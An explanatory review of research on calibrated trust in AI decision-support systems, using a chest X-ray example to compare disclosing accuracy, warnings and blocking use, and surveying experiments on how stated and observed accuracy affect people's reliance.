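# Calibrated trust in AI systems: test results, transparency and limits on use

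## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust is trust in an automated system that rises and falls with how well the system does its job. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers developed it for autopilots, ship navigation and factory control before applying it to artificial intelligence. It matters wherever a person can overrule a system that is often right but sometimes wrong.

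Suppose a doctor uses software that marks chest X-rays when it detects a collapsed lung. A patient arrives short of breath and the software marks the image, but the doctor sees nothing wrong. She may put a drain into a healthy chest if she follows the mark, or leave a dangerous condition untreated if she ignores it. She knows that the software is usually right, but she can't decide what to do about this image from that alone.

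The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definitions later reviews have largely kept, defines trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. A doctor relies on X-ray software when she acts on a mark it makes on an image, but she may also check the mark against a second image or override it. The software's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs on her hospital's patients and X-ray machines. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the software when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

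Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. It leads to two kinds of error. The doctor commits an error of commission if she drains a healthy chest because of the mark, despite what she saw herself. She commits an error of omission if she overlooks a collapsed lung on an unmarked image because she took the absence of a mark as an all-clear. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deference to a system despite contradictory evidence, which fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. Errors of omission are also easy to leave out of a study, because the person never receives advice she could have refused.

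### From misuse to calibration

In 1987 Bonnie Muir applied accounts of trust between people to operators and their machines. Lee and See credit her work, among others, for the notion of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Muir later ran experiments with Neville Moray on a simulated industrial process. As Lee and See report them, trust depended more on the machine's worst behaviour than on its typical behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. The second result makes sense because an operator can work around an error she can predict.

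Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching a system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that could have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

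False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the condition they want to detect is. For example, suppose software checks 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. It marks 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 images. The software is right on about 95 percent of all images, yet only 90 of its 585 marks, or roughly 15 percent, are correct. A doctor who has read "95 percent accurate" in the brochure and then finds that most marks are false may well start ignoring the marks.

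Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, refers to designers automating a function, or managers installing the automation, without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so when a doctor relies on a system too much or too little, the problem may stem from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

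### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See joined the two lines of work. Trust that exceeds a system's capability (overtrust) tends to produce misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) tends to produce disuse. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. But a single point on the diagonal is weak evidence that a person's trust is sound, and Lee and See added two measures, resolution and specificity.

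Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the software's success rate ranges from 50 to 99 percent across different kinds of image, but the doctor's trust ranges only from 75 to 85 percent, her trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. A doctor whose trust has functional specificity will doubt the software's heart measurements after seeing it measure heart size badly, but will still trust its marks for collapsed lungs. If her trust has temporal specificity, it changes as the software's performance changes from moment to moment, including when operating conditions (the circumstances of use that affect performance) change. A person can have good resolution but poor specificity. For example, the doctor may rightly lose much of her trust in bad heart measurements, but then also doubt a function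 that works.

Evidence is mixed on how well people achieve functional specificity without help. In the early experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust, describes two papers with contrary findings. In one, the failure of a subsystem reduced trust in the whole system. In the other, a single inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and trust them less. Lee and See suggest that specificity depends on what operators can see and what they are trying to achieve, which would make these findings compatible.

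Trust can be calibrated on average without being usefully calibrated. Suppose half of the hospital's images come from a fixed machine in the X-ray room and half from a portable machine at the bedside, and the software is much more accurate on images from the fixed one. The doctor has read the overall test result and expects the software to be right 80 percent of the time, whichever machine took the picture.

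| Images | Software is right | Doctor expects | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Portable machine | 65% | 80% | 15 points too high |
| All images | 80% | 80% | None |

Her trust matches the software's average accuracy exactly but is wrong in both of the conditions she works in. Suppose she is right 75 percent of the time on her own, with either machine. She believes the software is more accurate than she is with both, so she always follows it and is right 80 percent of the time. She would be right 85 percent of the time if she followed it only on the fixed machine's images and relied on her own judgment for the rest. A more accurate overall test result would not help her, because the one she has is already correct.

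### Informing the operator and restricting use

An overall test result, such as the 80 percent above, summarizes a large set of past cases. The doctor can use it to judge whether the software is worth having and how much to trust it at first. This stated accuracy may differ from the observed accuracy, which is the software's success rate in her own work.

A confidence score concerns one output. The software might attach "90 percent" to its mark on this patient's image, as its own estimate that the mark is correct. Such a score can vary from case to case, so it could in principle give the doctor the resolution that an average cannot. It is only as good as the software's estimate, however. If marks with a score of 90 percent turn out right six times in ten, the score will mislead her with great precision. (Engineers call a score calibrated when the two figures agree. That is a property of the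 software, separate from the calibration of anyone's trust.)

She can learn where performance drops from a statement of failure conditions, such as "less reliable on images from portable machines". The statement gives no estimate for the individual patient, and it helps only if she can recognise the condition when it arises. Lee and See recommended that designers show a system's past performance and how it depends on the situation. They added that little research had addressed how to keep trust appropriate as the context changes.

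The timing of the information also varies. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish between calibrating trust before or after a person uses a system and calibrating it during use. A test result usually comes beforehand and a confidence score comes with the output, while a warning about portable machines could appear in the training manual or on the screen next to the image. Many designers also explain how the system reached its output. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users must then judge from this explanation how well the system works, and that people differ in their ability to do so.

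A good reputation or a human-like appearance can make people trust a system more even though its reliability stays the same. Wischnewski and colleagues call the resulting trust unwarranted. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust".

Unlike these measures, a restriction on use takes the decision away from the doctor. The hospital could block the software on images from portable machines, by a rule or in the program itself, and the doctor would then read those images alone. She would no longer need to remember at three in the morning which machine took the image and adjust her trust accordingly. But the block would remove correct outputs along with wrong ones, and in the example 65 of every 100 outputs for those images were correct. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how well she performs without the software and how reliably she would have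 acted on a warning.

Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one that its operators cannot understand. They also propose giving the machine final authority over some time-critical decisions, which restricts the person rather than the machine.

The kind of task also matters. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation from delegation. In cooperation, the user accepts or rejects individual pieces of advice. In delegation, the system acts largely by itself, as in an automated car, and the user accepts or rejects it as a whole. The doctor with her X-rays can use a confidence score on each image. Someone using an automated car has fewer single outputs to refuse, so deciding where to use the system at all matters more.

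### How studies measure trust and reliance

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 16 used the Trust in Automation Scale, and others used questionnaires ranging from long validated scales to a single question. Many combined questionnaires with observations of behaviour, and a few recorded brain activity or eye movements.

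A trust rating alone cannot show calibration, because the researcher still has to match it to the system's capability. Researchers most commonly compare average ratings for a more reliable and a less reliable system, and count trust as calibrated if the better system scores higher. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people rank the systems correctly. People might give six out of seven to a system that is right 90 percent of the time and five to one that is right 60 percent of the time, and still trust the second far too much. Other studies correlate ratings with reliability as it changes. This comes closer to the definition, but a person who overreacts to every change could still look well calibrated. The underlying difficulty is that a rating of five out of seven has no exact equivalent in percent correct.

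A third method compares people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could either check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They were scored on both speed and accuracy. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could work out how many images a participant should hand over and measure how far above or below that number each participant went. However, a participant may delegate too much to avoid work rather than because they trust the aid too much.

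*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Eight recorded agreement, the share of decisions in which the person's answer matched the system's, and eight recorded switching, how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure shows whether the person was right to agree or to switch. If a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor who accepts those 80 answers and rejects the other 20 gets every case right. A doctor who accepts all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones also agrees with the system in 80 cases, but gets only 60 right.

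To tell such people apart, researchers have to know what each person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the system's answer and could revise. The informative cases are those where either the participant's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

| Person's first answer | System's advice | Final answer | Result |
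|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Older measures, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, use only the advice and the final answer. They count a person as overrelying if she was wrong before she received wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Newer measures exclude that case. But the two-step procedure differs from a doctor's actual work, where she often sees the mark before she has formed a view, and committing to an answer first may itself make people rely less on the system.

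Trust in a system and reliance on it can diverge. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A doctor who trusts the software may still not use it because she has no time or finds that opening it takes more effort than it saves. She may also follow software she distrusts because she is overloaded or trusts her own judgement even less. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. For these reasons, they hold that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A disclosure may change the ratings without changing any decisions.

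The people in these experiments also differ from the doctor. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two papers from medicine among the 96 papers they reviewed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI system. Studies in this literature mostly measure reliance among people with little training in the task and little to lose by getting it wrong.

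## When informing people is enough and when restricting use is better

A doctor deciding whether to follow her X-ray software has to compare its accuracy in operating condition c, p(c), with her own accuracy in that condition when she works without it, h(c). If all mistakes are equally bad, she should follow the software where p(c) is higher than h(c) and rely on her own judgement where it is lower.

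In the X-ray example with new figures, 80 percent of the hospital's images come from the fixed machine (condition A) and 20 percent from portable machines (condition B).

| Condition | Share of images | Software is right | Doctor alone is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed machine | 80% | 97.5% | 85% | Software |
| B: portable machine | 20% | 60% | 80% | Doctor |
| All images | 100% | 90% | 84% | |

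If she always follows the software, she is right on 78 + 12 = 90 percent of all images. If she follows it only in condition A, she is right on 78 + 16 = 94 percent. As in the earlier example, this gain can't be seen from the overall scores, which are 90 percent for the software and 84 percent for the doctor.

Overall scores would have been enough if the software had also been slightly more accurate than her on portable images, at 82 percent, say. She would then do best to always follow it, even though its accuracy would still drop by more than 15 points from one machine to the other. A drop matters to her decision only if it takes the software below her own accuracy. So besides a list of the software's weak spots, she needs h(c), her own accuracy in each condition, which tests of the software alone can't measure.

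### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a collapsed lung and draining a healthy chest. If one is worse than the other, she should compare expected harm instead. In each condition, she multiplies the number of misses by the harm of a miss and adds the number of false alarms times the harm of a false alarm. She does this for herself and for the software, and goes with whichever has the lower total.

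This can reverse the answer. Suppose 20 of every 100 portable images show a collapsed lung, and the software rarely misses one but raises many false alarms.

| Per 100 portable images | Misses | False alarms | Total wrong | Cost if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 38 | 40 | 48 |
| Doctor alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

She should now follow the software on portable images, even though it is wrong twice as often as she is on them. Following the software and relying on her own reading are equally good when a miss is 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, a hospital would be making a mistake if it blocked the software on portable images because of its 60 percent accuracy.

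The same reasoning applies to a single patient. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) models radiologists as acting when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should act when the odds are above 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 percent. The ratio differs between radiologists in the model, so two who agree on the probability may still act differently. A hospital that writes one restriction for everybody has to choose one ratio.

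### Comparing a warning with a block

So far the doctor has known which condition applies. Often someone has to detect it first, for example when the problem is a blurred image or an unusual patient. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of condition B images but also wrongly flags 10 percent of condition A images. If every 1,000 images include 200 from B and 800 from A, it flags 180 from B and 80 from A.

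If the hospital blocks the software on flagged images, the doctor reads all 260 alone. She reads 36 more of the 180 images from B correctly than the software would, because she is 20 points more accurate on them, but 10 fewer of the 80 from A, where she is 12.5 points less accurate. The net gain of 26 correct readings raises overall accuracy from 90 to 92.6 percent.

The hospital could instead show a warning and let her decide. If she heeds half of all warnings, whether the flag is right or wrong, she gets half the gain and half the loss. Accuracy is then 91.3 percent, 1.3 points lower than with the block.

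To see when a warning would win, let u be the share of correct flags she heeds and v the share of false flags she heeds. The warning then adds 36u − 10v correct readings per 1,000, against 26 for the block. It does better when

36(1 − u) < 10(1 − v).

The left side is what she loses by ignoring correct flags, and the right side is what she saves by ignoring false ones. Even if she ignores every false flag, she must heed more than 72 percent of the correct ones for the warning to work better than the block. If she can't tell correct flags from false ones at all, u equals v and the warning has only a fraction of the block's effect. The warning can then be better only if the block does more harm than good.

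False flags change the picture when they become common.

| Share of A images wrongly flagged | Block | Warning, heeds half of all flags | Warning, heeds 80% of correct and 30% of false flags | No warning or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.6% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 90% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 90% |

With 10 percent false flags, the more discerning doctor does almost exactly as well as the block, and with 20 percent she does better. The doctor who heeds flags at random does better than the block only in the bottom row, where she would do even better by ignoring the detector. The case for a warning over a block therefore depends on how well the doctor can judge the flags. The table also overstates the benefit of warnings in one respect. It assumes the doctor's behaviour stays the same as false flags increase, but people who meet many false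 alarms tend to stop responding to the true ones.

A block can also do more harm than good, as with a poor detector, when the condition it targets is rare. If only 2 percent of images were portable, the same detector would flag 18 of them per 1,000 images, along with 98 from the fixed machine. Blocking the flagged images would gain fewer than 4 correct readings and lose about 12. If each image file records which machine took it, the hospital can identify portable images without error, and blocking them avoids this problem and delivers the full 94 percent.

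### Why accurate information can make decisions worse

In theory, restricting people's use of an AI system is unnecessary. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a person who updates her beliefs by the laws of probability and knows how reliable each source is. She always does at least as well with the system's estimate as the system does alone. Extra information can't harm her, apart from the time it takes to read, because she can ignore it. The case for restricting use therefore depends on how far real people fall short of this ideal.

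Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the system was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

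The researchers trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own reading although both came partly from the same image. Too little weight would not by itself make advice harmful, because moving even part of the way towards good evidence improves a judgement, but ignoring the overlap can. Suppose a patient's symptoms make a collapsed lung as likely as not, and the image then looks clear enough to put the odds at three to one against. The software reaches the same odds from the same features of the image. The true probability is still 25 percent, but a doctor who counts the two as separate evidence multiplies the odds to nine to one against and arrives at 10 percent. If the patient should get a drain whenever the probability is above 17 percent, the doctor would have been right to insert one based on her own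 reading, but now wrongly decides against it, even though the software made no error.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the benefit of advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for how badly she combines the two. Withholding the advice is better when the penalty exceeds that value. In their model, even a person who double-counts the evidence she shares with the system gains from advice that draws mostly on evidence she doesn't have. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak system harms her, while advice from a strong one helps. When the overlap is high, the best option is always to let either her or the system decide alone. These are mathematical results about one kind of error, so they show where to expect harm, but its size has to be measured.

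A hospital considering a block should compare the doctor with the software to the doctor without it, which is a different comparison from the doctor's own. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of showing an output as the person's expected error without it minus her expected error with it, for cases of that kind. The paper proves that the best policy is to show the output only where this value is positive and, if showing it takes money or time, only where the value is largest. If a doctor follows the software blindly, her accuracy is the same as the software's, so this rule gives the same answer as comparing p(c) with h(c). Otherwise the answers can differ, because a system less accurate than the doctor may still be worth showing if it catches things she misses and she can tell when it has.

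Sometimes it is better to restrict the person's role than the AI system's. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false while showing them an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the system was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the system alone, mostly because they relied too much on their own information. The researchers used these results to predict how well five ways of dividing the work between people and the system would perform, then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the system decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people, who could see its estimate. Hiding the estimate from those people made no detectable difference, so almost all the benefit came from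 dividing the cases.

That finding depends on letting the system make some decisions alone. When people had to make every decision, showing them the estimate improved accuracy significantly. So informing people can be well worth doing when the law or public opinion rules out automatic decisions, even if it adds little when decisions are already divided well between people and the system. The participants were also laypeople checking encyclopaedia-style facts, with little of the private knowledge that a doctor has about a patient.

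### The case for restricting use

Patterns in rare failures are hard for one user to spot. Suppose the software is wrong 40 percent of the time in a condition that turns up once in 200 images, and 2.5 percent of the time otherwise. A doctor who reads 1,000 images in a month meets the condition five times and gets two wrong outputs from it, along with about 25 from everything else. To spot the pattern, she would have to find out that all of these were wrong, which may take weeks if it happens at all, and then notice what two of them had in common. The hospital or the manufacturer can pool thousands of cases and see the pattern before any one doctor could.

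Other arguments go back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied operators who watched over automatic control systems in industrial plants and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left the operators with the rest, including some of the hardest tasks. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

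Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in monitoring itself. A company installs an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how they could know which to accept. The system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" instead of degrading gradually.

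People also need time to take over from an automatic system. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding and must act on very little information. Her skill may also have faded, although the situation calls for more skill than usual.

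Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops and how much is lost by stopping. Where shutting down is simple and causes little loss, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, a person can't respond in time, so the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so it needs a way to stabilise itself or a highly practised crew.

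These arguments are much stronger for delegation, where a person steps in only when the system fails, than for a doctor who examines every image herself. She isn't passively monitoring a display, and blocking her software causes about as little disruption as a shutdown can. With delegation, the timing of a restriction also matters. A rule that keeps an automated car off certain roads leaves the driver in control from the start, whereas a system that switches itself off halfway along the road creates the sudden handover that Bainbridge warned about.

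### The case against restricting use

The most obvious drawback of blocking the software's output is losing its good advice. In the example, the detector wrongly flagged 80 fixed-machine images. The software would have been right on 78 of them, while the doctor alone gets 68 right. On portable images, the block also removes every output that would have shown her something she missed.

A badly drawn limit can do more damage than this, and drawing one well takes data that hospitals may not have. To estimate the benefit of showing an output, Giacchetta and colleagues need records of people deciding similar cases with and without it, assigned as if at random. They calculate that if a policy shows the output on a share B of cases, and its estimates of the benefit have a root-mean-square error of e, the error rate can exceed that of never showing the output by at most e times the square root of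 B. This holds even if the policy shows the output wherever it estimates any benefit at all. With outputs shown on a quarter of cases and estimates off by 10 percentage points, the maximum increase is 5 points, though the actual increase may be much smaller. Their policy is also designed for an average staff member, so it may withhold the output from a specialist who would have used it well.

Experts often know something about the case that the system doesn't. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI system couldn't see. A doctor might also know that a particular portable image is unusually sharp, or that the detector always flags patients with a pacemaker. In the arithmetic above, such knowledge raises u and lowers v. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge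 helped to found, argues more broadly that human factors engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, when few of their own procedures and designs would work without it. But experts don't necessarily combine what they know with the system's predictions well. The same radiologists misused those predictions even though they had useful information of their own.

People may also draw conclusions from a missing output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding doubtful predictions offset part of the harm from inaccurate ones, but that clinicians who knew the system was abstaining made more false negative errors. However, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found in a large experiment that advice given only when it was likely to help led to better decisions than constant advice.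 Giacchetta and colleagues compared their policy with letting participants choose when to see the support. The policy did better on one task and about as well on another, and the researchers suspect that people follow advice less readily when they haven't requested it.

Bainbridge's observations about skill give reasons both for and against a block. A block returns the hardest images to a doctor who may have lost practice, which lowers h(c). In the example, the block loses 10 correct readings on wrongly flagged images, so it must gain more than 10 on the 180 flagged portable ones. It no longer does so once her accuracy on portable images falls from 80 percent to below about 66. But the block also gives her practice, because she reads 260 of every 1,000 images alone. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. A restriction must apply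 often enough to preserve skill, and one that takes effect only twice a year gives the doctor too little practice and exposes any skill she has lost.

### Separating too much reliance from reliance in the wrong places

Choosing between informing people and restricting use requires knowing what kind of mistake people make. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with conflicting evidence from earlier experiments. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. But most of the mistakes researchers count are wrong outputs that people accepted, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

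Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the system's. They define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the system's answer. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker choosing between the same two answers. The baseline is the result of always following the system or always following the person, whichever is better. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result when using all the information available in each case.

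In the X-ray example, suppose that each image either shows a collapsed lung or doesn't, that the doctor's and the software's errors are unrelated within each condition, and that the type of machine is the only clue to which of them is right. They disagree on 222 of 1,000 images. The software is right in 117 of the 134 disagreements from the fixed machine, and the doctor is right in 64 of the 88 from portable machines. The baseline is 90 percent and the benchmark is 94 percent. Three doctors could handle the 222 disagreements as follows.

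| Doctor | Follows software in | Right on all images | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it only on fixed-machine images | 134 of 222 | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 222 of 222 | 90% | 4 points | 0 |
| Follows it in 134 cases picked at random | 134 of 222 | 87.6% | 0 | 6.4 points |

Reliance loss is the accuracy lost by following the system too often or too rarely. Guo and colleagues measure it by holding the ideal decision-maker to the person's reliance level and seeing how far the score falls below the benchmark. The gap between that score and the person's own is discrimination loss, which comes from following the system in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, here four points, so the random doctor's discrimination loss would be 1.6. She follows the software exactly as often as she should but does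 worse than a doctor who always follows it.

The table also shows a weakness in scoring people by whether each output they accepted was right. The best doctor in the table accepts 17 wrong outputs and rejects 24 right ones, because the software sometimes fails on the fixed machine and sometimes succeeds on the portable one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a common measure that counts how often people switch from a wrong first answer to the system's right one. On that measure, the doctor would score 117 out of 141, or 83 percent, although nobody could do better with what she knows.

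Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed its advice too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions. Telling such people the system's overall accuracy, or urging them to be more sceptical, would not address this larger problem. They need help judging the advice in individual cases, or a restriction on which cases they can use the system for.

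Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The system was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker who also had the human answers could hardly have improved on always following it. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. A remedy for one kind of error may therefore do nothing for the other, or make it slightly worse.

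The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions still held under a more cautious calculation that grouped similar cases. Their method also can't be used to determine whether someone follows the system in the wrong cases because she misjudges the system or because she misjudges herself. She would need different information to correct each error.

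### The objection that calibration means agreement

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to how researchers test calibrated trust. The usual method, they write, is to make a system more or less trustworthy and count how often people follow it. This count is used to measure both trust and reliance, though they are separate ideas, so the test measures only whether people agree with the system at the right rate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that record only one general trust rating.

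Guo and colleagues' measures address part of this objection, since they score people by results and can show that a person who agrees with the AI at the right rate is still choosing badly. Benk and Sokol reply that the method works only for what they call small-world problems, where someone has already settled what the options are, what each outcome is worth and which answer is correct. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. Her AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, she follows it, and she slips on wet ground because the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain. Her trust in the tool is well placed, but she had also wondered whether to wait or turn back, and knowing which path was shorter could not settle that.

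Some medical decisions depend on more than a correct diagnosis. A doctor may agree with the software that a lung has collapsed and still have to ask whether a frail patient wants a drain. The diagnosis itself can also lack a firm answer. Agarwal and colleagues had to score their radiologists against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the chest conditions they studied. In that setting p(c) and h(c) measure agreement with experts, so a doctor who correctly saw something that all five missed would be marked wrong.

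Benk and Sokol don't reject calibration for well-defined problems, and they admit that it is difficult to judge decisions by the process behind them. They present an argument but no experiment, so their paper doesn't show that people decide better when a system helps them frame the problem. They do treat trust as one of several ways to cope with uncertainty. People can delegate by following an AI recommendation, and they can also adopt rules in advance so that they don't have to decide each case afresh. A hospital that blocks its software on portable images has adopted such a rule, though whoever writes the rule still needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

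## Experiments on telling people how accurate a system is overall

A hospital that lets its doctors use X-ray software on every image can at least tell them how often the software is right. Researchers have proposed such disclosures to help people use a system's recommendations well, but *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no experiment had yet shown conclusively whether the information helps, or whom it helps. People can also learn a system's accuracy by watching it succeed and fail.

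### Seeing an automated aid make mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its verdict on each slide. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

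Students who had learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it was not reliable enough to justify this. Knowing the cause of the errors could have helped them identify the slides on which to doubt the aid, but they seem to have used it to excuse the errors instead.

### Stated accuracy before and after use

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the effect of a stated accuracy figure from the effect of experience with the model. They recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about one of the daters, including how that person had rated their date, and predicted whether the dater would want a second meeting.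 They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

Some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy beforehand. Others read that it had made correct predictions for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the daters in a large earlier test. The researchers had built four models with those scores and chosen dates on which all four made the same predictions, so every participant saw identical advice. After making predictions for 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent, and then made predictions for 20 more.

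In the first half, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60 or 70 percent, or no figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between participants in how often they switched from their own answer to the model's. In the second half, after participants had seen the model's score, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4 percent. Paying some participants an extra ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

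A second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether the stated accuracy still matters when the model does much better or worse than 80 percent. Participants read that the model was 60 or 90 percent accurate. Among those who then saw it get all 20 dates right, people who had read 90 percent still followed it more than people who had read 60 percent. Among those who saw it score 55 percent, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the stated figure. They did detect one in a third experiment, which had 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50 and 90 percent), so seeing a model perform poorly probably weakens the influence of its stated accuracy without removing it.

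The third experiment also measured the effect of seeing the model perform. The model scored 55, 80 or 100 percent in the first half and gave everyone the same predictions in the second. Participants who had seen it do better followed it more, whichever accuracy figure they had read at the start.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy in one study. They gave 1,224 people the same kind of speed-dating task, with help from a system whose stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent and whose observed accuracy was 55 or 95 percent. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

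| Measure, after people saw the model's score | Effect of higher stated accuracy | Effect of higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| How often people agreed with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| How often they switched to its answer | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust they reported | 0.10 (may be zero) | 0.77 |

Experience with the model had a larger effect than the stated accuracy on every measure, and about four times the effect on switching. A high stated accuracy led people to switch more only if they had seen the model perform well. Even before participants saw the model's score, the stated accuracy had only a modest effect. Among those whose model went on to score 55 percent, participants told it was 90 percent accurate switched 5.5 percentage points more often than those told 60 percent. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, which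 changed how likely people thought the prediction was to be right but did not reliably change how often they followed it.

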